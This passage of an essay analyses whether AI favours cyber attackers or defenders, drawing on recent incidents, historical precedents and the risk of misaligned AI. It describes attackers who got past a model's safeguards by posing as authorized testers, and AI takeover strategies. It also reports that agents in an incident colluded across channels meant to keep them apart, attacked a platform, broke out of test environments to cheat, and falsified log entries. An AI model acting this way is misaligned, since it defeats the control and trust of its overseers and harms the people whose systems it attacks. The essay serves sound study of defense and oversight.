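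Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws were serious. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so people spend less time investigating false reports. An intrusion detector has no comparable way to check its alarms.

### How long the head start lasted

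Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not get everything the partners had.

Safeguards like these don't work on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. In August the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released one named GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's count, the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. It also scored higher than Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. That comparison means little, because Epoch AI had judged in June that the best models were already near CyberGym's ceiling, and GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests.

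Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, nevertheless treat the release of GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models similar to Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the American government's AI testing center rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. If the two models are comparable, the defenders' head start lasted about four months.

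In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to estimate that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by six to seven months. Counting back that far from mid-October gives a date around the announcement of Mythos Preview. The lag looks longer than four months because GLM-5.3 had already been out for two months by then.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on short tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a newer Chinese model matched an Anthropic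 model from June on three new ranges.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of about March or April 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
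| AISI, December, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a lag of only 93 days for general AI ability on 3 December. Barry's estimate differs partly because it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models were already too good for restricted release to matter. AISI's results suggest that this became true a few months later. Since October, Anthropic has tried to preserve some of the defenders' advantage by letting security professionals apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks.

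### What attackers did

Attackers were already using AI before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was doing authorized tests for a security company. It then searched networks, wrote exploits and collected passwords, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Some of the model's output was made up, and some of the passwords it reported did not work.

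A year later such attacks were no longer rare. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers use software that security testers built to test their clients' networks with AI agents, and combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

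According to the NCSC, these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses. Their agents look for a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, search more thoroughly than a person would, and learn from each failure immediately. AI agents that broke into real systems during security tests that summer mostly got in by similarly basic means. The attackers' agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. It thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

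Meanwhile, software makers were patching at a record rate. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Yet as of 3 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

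These reports are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can become more common without total exploitation growing as fast as the number of known flaws, especially if some attackers have merely switched tools. Defenders and attackers were also largely working on different problems. Patching Linux does not protect a password left in a public file, so the record patching could not have stopped many of the attacks the NCSC describes.

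### Patches as instructions for attackers

Attackers can also learn from patches. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code days or weeks before users receive it. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong, and attackers can still exploit the flaw on users' machines until the update arrives.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attempt to do this for Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. They gave the model only the information available when each version came out. The model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited, without a click. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Building it cost about $1,000 in computing per version and took as little as 12 hours. The model never refused, though the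 researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

The exploit was harder to build than a reader might infer from the $1,000 figure. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in all, part of it on building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, though a better model or better instructions might succeed.

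Organizations that install patches slowly lose the most from this change. A company that takes 30 days to install a patch is exposed for 5 days if attackers need 25 days to turn the patch into an exploit, and for 28 days if they need only 2. Every additional patch gives attackers another chance, so a surge in flaw-finding that protects people with automatic updates can make a slow organization less safe for a time. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but even a week is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship.

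### Why Chismon expects attackers to gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers even when both have the same models. Martin (2026) summarizes Chismon's argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking agent can detect when it has succeeded, because the exploit runs or the malware reports back. It can try thousands of variations and keep what works. A defending agent that changes a firewall rule gets no such signal. If no breach follows, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

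The other part is that an attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, while a defender's mistake can disrupt live systems. A bad patch can cut off every remote employee, and a wrong firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between such a mistake and an attack, except that they can blame the defender. A person therefore has to approve each risky action and answer for it, which slows the defender to human speed.

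CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update supports Chismon's point about the harm mistakes can do, as does DARPA's 2016 contest, in which a machine that did nothing would have beaten most of those that patched. But he overstates the contrast if his argument is taken to cover all defense. A developer repairing a flaw in a test copy has a fairly clear signal, since the exploit should stop working while the program's other tests still pass. Mistakes also hurt spies, because a clumsy agent can reveal an operation that took months to prepare.

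Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. He proposes judging an automated action by how far it reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and whether the result is predictable and reversible. Temporarily disconnecting one laptop would meet these criteria far better than rewriting the rules of a hospital's main firewall.

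His agency is trying to overcome this limit with Cyber Shield, a national project it announced in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a plan for "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain or repair them, at first in government and critical industries. The agents would share what they learned and could block a malicious web address nationwide. The NCSC admits the project faces significant delivery challenges, and Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defense safe enough to deploy.

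Security companies doubt that organizations with old equipment and slow patching can keep up with such agents. One tester told Computer Weekly that weak passwords and badly configured systems often expose British organizations more than missing patches do. Cyber Shield's agents could find some of these weaknesses, but somebody would still have to fix them.

### Removing flaws before release

People who expect defenders to win in the long run put most of their hope in software that has not been released yet. Anthropic argues that the models that find flaws in old programs can also help write new programs with far fewer. A developer can search a program for flaws before attackers see it, when there are no users to disrupt and no urgent decisions to make.

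Suppose a new program has 100 flaws, and the developer's model finds 80 of them, which the developer removes before release. An attacker then searches the released program with the same model. If the model always finds the same kinds of flaws, the attacker finds nothing. If instead each search has an 80 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the attacker finds 16 of the remaining 20 on average. But in that case the developer can also search again before release, and after three searches an average of 100 × 0.2³ = 0.8 flaws would remain. When both sides have the same model, the advantage goes to whoever searches first and most thoroughly, and only the developer can search before release.

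The argument has two weak points. Software stays in use for years, so attackers will eventually search it with better models than its developers had. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful and still missed a flaw for 27 years. Developers also keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search whenever the code or the models change. They also have to fix the flaws they find without breaking anything, which even the best systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did not always manage.

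Curl is the best evidence for the optimists so far, because a much stronger model found almost nothing in it after earlier AI tools had searched it. Firefox is evidence against them. Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview and rated it as highly as elite human researchers, yet GLM-5.3 could still break into the browser that autumn, partly through a flaw nobody had reported. Firefox is much larger than curl and changes constantly, so its developers may need far longer to reach the point where a stronger model finds almost nothing, if they can reach it at all.

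This long-run case is consistent with Chismon's argument, which is mainly about organizations that have to protect existing systems today. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, argues that organizations can keep an advantage if they prepare now. Whether they keep it depends more on how quickly they can act on a model's findings than on which model they have.

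### Costs and losses so far

Searching for software flaws is cheap for both defenders and attackers. If Glasswing's participants had used all $100 million of free access to find 10,000 flaws, each flaw would have cost $10,000, not counting the staff who checked and repaired them. AISI estimated that one attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The network had no active defenders, and the model did not complete the attack.

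The cost-exchange ratio depends heavily on who has to install the patch. Suppose an exploit costs $1,000 and targets a browser that updates itself. If the developer spends $10,000 on the repair, the ratio is 10, and that repair protects every user. If 10,000 companies must instead each spend $500 to test and install a patch by hand, they spend $5 million in total and the ratio is 5,000. Real costs vary too much for these ratios to serve as estimates, but the comparison shows why automatic updates may help defenders more than a better model would.

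It is too early to say how much attackers have gained, because annual figures on ransom payments and break-ins in 2026 will not appear until 2027. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a month that some people called "Black October", when a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures strained the companies that respond to break-ins. He thinks the strain is a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into patching. The disclosures do not show how much damage attackers did, however. Hackers may also have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, though Lambert cautions that exchanges suffered large thefts long before AI could help.

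Nobody yet knows how much harm Glasswing prevented, either. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and attackers might not have exploited most of the 10,000 flaws even if they had found them. The record number of patches could mean either that defenders are using up a large but limited stock of old flaws or that better models will keep finding more. If the stock is running out, searches of well-maintained programs should find fewer serious flaws each year even as the models improve.

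## General rules drawn from the cases

### Jervis and the security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published the best-known attempt to explain when technology favors attack and when it favors defense. He started from the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. Jervis thought the dilemma was mild if defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones and technology and geography made territory easier to hold than to take.

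He asked how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose one country spends $100 million on such forces, and each side's new weapons also threaten the other. If 50 cents offsets a dollar, the neighbor spends $50 million, the first country responds with $25 million, and their combined spending never exceeds $200 million. If it takes $1.50, the responses are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or gives up.

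Governments can misjudge whether attack or defense has the advantage. Most European leaders before 1914 expected attackers to win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Britain and France then expected defense to dominate the next war, while Germany looked for ways to avoid another deadlock. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses to slow an arms race, which fits Jervis's account.

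Countries can be better off when attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two countries that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need large forces to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

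### Levy's objection

The political scientist Jack Levy concluded in 1984 that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful for studying history. Different writers had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, the benefit of striking first, the relative cost of attack and defense, or features of weapons such as mobility. These definitions can disagree about whether the same weapon favors attack or defense. Poison gas supports his conclusion, since it soon stopped winning territory on the Western Front but kept injuring soldiers in large numbers.

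Whether a weapon favors attackers or defenders also depends on who has it. The machine gun helped attackers in colonial wars, when usually only they had it, and helped defenders in the First World War, when both sides had it.

Scholars can avoid much of this confusion by specifying who the two sides are, what the attacker wants, and how success is measured, as Garfinkel and Dafoe do. But findings this specific may have little bearing on another pair of opponents with the same weapons.

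### Horowitz on money and organization

The political scientist Michael Horowitz focuses more on what an armed force needs to adopt a technology than on what the technology does. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he restates his "adoption capacity theory", which holds that the first mover's advantage depends on how much money and organizational change adoption requires. The money required depends partly on whether armed forces can buy the technology commercially or must develop it themselves. Organizational change is hardest when a technology alters what an armed force considers its main task or threatens the status of its leaders.

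Expensive military equipment tends to stay with rich countries. Technology that businesses also want spreads faster, as railroads did in the nineteenth century. But buying it may not be enough. Every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, yet Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct an army quickly.

A country can invent a technology and still lose the advantage. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its officers had made their careers in battleships and mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the ships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval war. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

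British air defense in 1940 supports Horowitz's theory, because Britain had cruder radar than Germany but organized its use much better. The theory is less secure as a general rule. Critics reanalyzed his data on the spread of suicide bombing and found that the data no longer supported the theory, though they agreed that organization matters for other military innovations.

### When both sides invest more

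Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in some kinds of conflict, when attacker and defender increase their effort in the same proportion, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. A wall along half a border is of little use if the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length may much more than double its value.

They apply the idea to an invasion in which the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly. Suppose the front has ten points, at most one division from each side can fight at any point, and attackers lose twice the strength of the defenders they meet. Their formula gives these results for equal armies.

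| Divisions on each side | Defending divisions at each point | Points attacked | Divisions that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender is spread thin and the attacker can concentrate against a few points. The RAF's bomber stream concentrated in the same way against a few of Germany's thinly spread radar boxes. As both armies grow, the defender fills the gaps.

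### The same pattern in software flaws

Searching for software flaws can follow a similar course. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attacker finds 100*p* of them on average, and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, so the number that only the attacker knows is

- 100*p*(1 − *p*).

| *p* | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws both know |
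|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws the defender has missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, better tools help the defender more than the attacker. Mythos Preview found very little in curl, which may be close to the point where each side can find nearly all the flaws.

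This result assumes, among other things, that the two sides search independently. Their finds may overlap more than chance would produce, for example because both sides use the same model. If *r* is the correlation between their finds, the attacker alone finds 100*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) flaws. With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.4, that is 15 flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do, which would favor the defender, so they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

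The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, a flaw that both sides know remains usable until people install the patch. At *p* = 0.9 there are 81 such flaws, nine times as many as the attacker alone knows, so slow patching could easily outweigh everything the defender gains from a better search.

The defender can never finish if updates keep adding flaws. Suppose each monthly update adds 20 flaws, both sides then search the whole program, and the defender immediately repairs everything it finds. The attacker's stock of usable flaws settles at about 2 after each round of repairs if *p* is 0.9, and at about 13 if *p* is 0.5. If the program never changed, repeated searches would bring that stock toward zero.

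An attacker gains most from better search when the defender's search is poor. If the defender finds half of all flaws, an attacker that goes from finding 50 percent to finding 90 percent increases the share that only it has found from 25 to 45 percent. If the defender finds 90 percent, even an attacker that finds every flaw has only 10 percent to itself. These figures again assume that the two sides' searches are independent. If the attacker's tool finds kinds of flaws that the defender's tool always misses, the defender can't remove them by searching more with the same tool.

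Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume at first that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort. They report that the pattern remains when they account for later flaws usually being harder to find, but a defender may then have to spend far more than the simple model suggests before gaining the advantage.

### Where more investment keeps helping the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender eventually gains the advantage if it can stop an attack at any point it covers fully and can afford to cover every point fully. Sometimes less is enough, as in the invasion example, where half a division at each point stopped every attack. Against missiles, however, full coverage is probably out of reach. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting the missile assigned to it, and every missile that survives hits the target, then the expected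 number of hits is

- *A*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

With equal numbers of missiles and interceptors and *P* at 50 percent, ten missiles score 5 hits and a hundred score 50. A defender might avoid this by launching far more interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough defensive swarms could keep attackers out of the airspace around a target.

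### Tabarrok and O'Keefe on whether the balance changes

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the offense-defense balance seldom changes much, even when technology does. War deaths as a share of world population rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend. Computing power had become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks did not threaten a large part of the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks.

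Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also threatens its user. Britain delayed using chaff for fear of retaliation, which fits this explanation. He concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defense need strong evidence.

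Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy, replied that war deaths don't measure the balance between offense and defense. That balance is between particular opponents, and a strong defense can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He suggested looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than any four political units could have held 100,000 years ago. This suggests that conquest has often succeeded.

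Other critics pointed out that Tabarrok's graph has a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes look modest. In a world of 8 billion people, 1 death per 100,000 means 80,000 deaths a year, while 100 per 100,000 means 8 million. They also objected that people decide how much to expose to attack. If computers had been impossible to defend, businesses would have put less online, and losses might still have been a small share of a much smaller internet economy. Encryption is a clear exception to Tabarrok's rule, since modern ciphers are far harder to break than Enigma was.

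O'Keefe's strongest point is that a temporary advantage can have permanent effects. A society destroyed by a stronger neighbor gains nothing if the balance of power later recovers. In New Zealand's Musket Wars, for example, many people died before the threatened tribes had muskets too.

He was less sure about the deadliest wars. At first he argued that they had become deadlier, because no war before 1600 had killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year and several did afterward. A reader replied that war deaths vary so widely that a few huge wars can't establish a trend, and O'Keefe said this had significantly changed his mind. For the same reason, the record is weak reassurance, since six centuries contain too few very large wars to show how bad the next one could be.

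### The leader's protective advantage

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how defenders can stay ahead as a dangerous technology spreads. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they note that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let small developers match what only the leaders could afford before. But the leaders can use the same savings to build more capable models. They are therefore likely to discover a dangerous capability first, and can use those models to prepare defenses before others have it.

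How long defenders have before attackers can afford the same capability depends on how fast training costs fall. At the image classifier's rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years. If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, anyone who obtains them can skip that wait. Project Glasswing's head start lasted only about four months if GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was comparable to Mythos Preview.

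The leader's advantage also shrinks as a technology approaches its performance limit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer would gain almost nothing from a better one. It can still run more copies, which may be enough against an individual but not against a government with its own data centers. Where attack is inherently much easier than defense, having both better models and more copies may not be enough.

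Having the better model doesn't ensure that anyone will use it for defense. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect that governments may have to pay companies to build defenses. Some defenses would also need permission to read private messages or to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for human approval. Leading developers that slow down to make their models safer may lose part of their lead, and a model that its developers cannot control would be hard to use for defense.

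## What the precedents say about misaligned AI

### Copying the attacker's strategy

People own the world's data centers, factories, banks and armies, so a misaligned AI would have to take these or persuade people to give them up. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the premise that humanity now has all the power and would have to make a mistake to lose any of it. If most of the AI that people run does what they want, they can also use it to copy whatever a misaligned system does to gain money, computers or allies.

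In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this hope more precise. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that works about as well. Success here means gaining "flexible influence", such as money, knowledge and computing power, which are useful for almost any purpose.

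The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, because an extra mark never hurts the player who has it.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, by symmetry each of the 100 parties can expect to end up with 1 percent of the total, and people together keep 99 percent. Christiano took this argument from another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor.

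The symmetry holds only if people's AI serves them and is about as capable as the misaligned one. The total that the two sides compete for also has to be fixed. Otherwise, an AI that does not care whether people survive can threaten to destroy things they value, and they may have no equally painful threat to make in return. People also have to want long-run influence as much as the AI does. Christiano worries that some will neglect the distant future, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

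The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may fail to copy a subtle strategy because they cannot understand it. An AI that defers to its users would then repeat their mistakes, while a misaligned AI would exploit them. Christiano replied that users don't need to understand the strategy. They can ask their AI to gather flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and the AI can judge for itself which resources will be useful. Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had not explained how an AI could respect its users' wishes at every step and still compete with one without that limit.

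### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to strengthen their defenses before any such contest begins. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. The protective technologies include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

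His reasons are partly political. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he contrasts island trading powers, which he thinks tended to value freedom and openness, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The pattern has large exceptions, such as Britain, which was protected by the sea and still conquered much of the world.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to a forecast in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the attacker's abilities grow enormously in this forecast while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He argues that if AI had cured cancer and aging by January 2029, then by mid-2030 people would probably have wearable devices that could make and inject treatments on the spot. Local factories could produce these devices without global supply chains.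 He also argues that a person facing a brilliantly manipulative AI could have help from a slightly weaker AI that works only for that person.

This is a good objection to any story in which only the attacker makes progress. But in the forecast, the AI that attacks people also made most of the progress, so it could have weakened the defenses while designing them. Buterin's argument therefore depends on people having capable AI that is independent of the attacker.

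### Small conquerors and cheap attacks

Daniel Kokotajlo, that forecast's lead author, argues that an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. His precedents are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. All three had small forces with somewhat better technology, and they exploited divisions among far larger populations.

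Critics replied that smallpox and other diseases accounted for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque in Asia, and a critic responded that Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, not whole civilizations. In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

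All three conquests succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a small force wins. They do show that an attacker can win after starting with far less than half of the power. Local allies made up nearly all of the army that took the Aztec capital. A misaligned AI might likewise depend on people it had paid, deceived or persuaded, so defenders may want to watch for signs of such recruitment.

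A misaligned AI might not stay outnumbered, either. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could still win if they outnumbered people and coordinated against them. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that well-behaved AI could simply match an out-of-control AI. In a passage quoted by Max Ra, he lists things only the out-of-control AI would do, such as stealing resources, spreading lies and causing wars, pandemics or blackouts. He adds that it would not need to get people with different opinions to agree. The first difference lies in what each side is willing to do, so building better models could not remove it.

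Some fields may favor attack so strongly that equal technology is not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would let rogue actors cause catastrophes that only experts could cause before. A new virus can spread while people are still designing, making and distributing a vaccine. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* names three properties that would together make a shared technology a poor protection:

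- attack is easier than defense,
- intelligence counts for more than material resources, and
- starting an attack costs little.

The post concludes that all three properties probably hold for advanced AI. Most of the historical contests lacked at least one. Nuclear weapons, for example, favored attack but took a large industry to build. Someone with a dangerous virus might need much less. The second property is the hardest to judge because no earlier attacker was much more intelligent than the defender.

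### Defenders that share the attacker's flaw

An AI defender, unlike a British gas mask in the First World War, could choose to help the attacker. It might do so, or fail to notice the attacker, if developers built both AIs in the same way. The closest human precedent is a force of about 2,000 men, armed by Italy, who defected to Ethiopia before the Battle of Adwa.

Shared errors would do harm even if the AIs did not share aims. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, all three miss about 5 percent, and adding more monitors of the same kind will not reduce that.

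An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of both problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart during a security test, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organization.

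Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. Yet in roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. A defender could not have relied on some copies of the model to report the others. Some agents saw no obvious way to report what they had found, and that part of the cause may be easy to fix.

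The investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though the same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

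Hugging Face's experience was more encouraging. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, and that other AI agents reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. "We detected and dissected it largely with AI of our own," the company said in a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK. The attacking agents had reached private data before they were detected, but the defending AI systems worked against them and did not join them.

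Defenders can reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using models from different developers, or older and weaker models that they have more reason to trust. They can also have people check a random sample of the results. Nobody knows how independent the models are. Developers train them on much the same text with similar methods, so two companies' models may share errors that neither has found.

### An attacker already inside

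A misaligned AI may start out on its developer's computers, with passwords, money and a share of the work, whereas the Germans had to carry their gas to the front. The Soviet Union had similar inside access through its spies in the American bomb project. Such access can also go undetected for a long time: intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor went unnoticed for more than a year on average.

The July agents also started from inside OpenAI. The company has said that its agents had been communicating through unapproved channels during training since May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments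 to cheat on tasks.

An inside attacker can tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found entries falsified by agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they point out that more skillful ones would have been harder to detect.

Developers running an AI on their own machines have advantages that a company hunting for spies lacks. They can record what the AI does, run thousands of copies in staged situations, compare the results and switch it off. Card issuers benefit similarly from owning their network. Developers keep these advantages only while they control the records and the off switch, so they would want to keep both on systems the AI cannot reach.

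The July agents broke into real systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, mainly to cheat on a test. Most wanted to learn how it was scored, and many had tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Greenblatt (2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI had turned off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate against their instructions, but weak evidence about what a capable AI with long-term aims would do.

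### Waiting for approval

Whoever runs a defensive AI would have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers the possible operators. An AI run by a security company could do little beyond its clients' own servers. One run by the police could act only after a crime, and only inside the country. An army or secret service could act abroad but might start a war by doing so. A misaligned AI would ignore all these limits, and if it could gain power by legal means, such as persuasion, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

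If an AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner will probably welcome defenders' help. But an owner may not believe that the AI is dangerous, or may even want it to take over. Defenders would then need legal authority to act against the owner's wishes.

Chismon's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders applies more strongly to misaligned AI, because the harm from a delay could be much greater. Britain waited about sixteen months to use chaff while officials argued over retaliation, and it lost bombers that chaff might have saved. Rules can also hinder defenders unexpectedly. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the staff from criminals. According to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*, the investigators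 had to use other models.

However, human approval sometimes prevents a disaster. If Soviet policy in 1983 had been to launch automatically on a satellite warning, Petrov could not have stopped the launch. How much to automate therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bank can let software refuse a payment in a second because a wrong refusal does little harm. Defenders could likewise agree in advance that software may isolate a suspect computer or pause a suspect model, and leave irreversible actions to people.

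Being lawful also lets defenders borrow money, hire staff openly, work with the authorities and ask the public for help. A misaligned AI could get some of this by fraud, but it would lose most of it once people found out.
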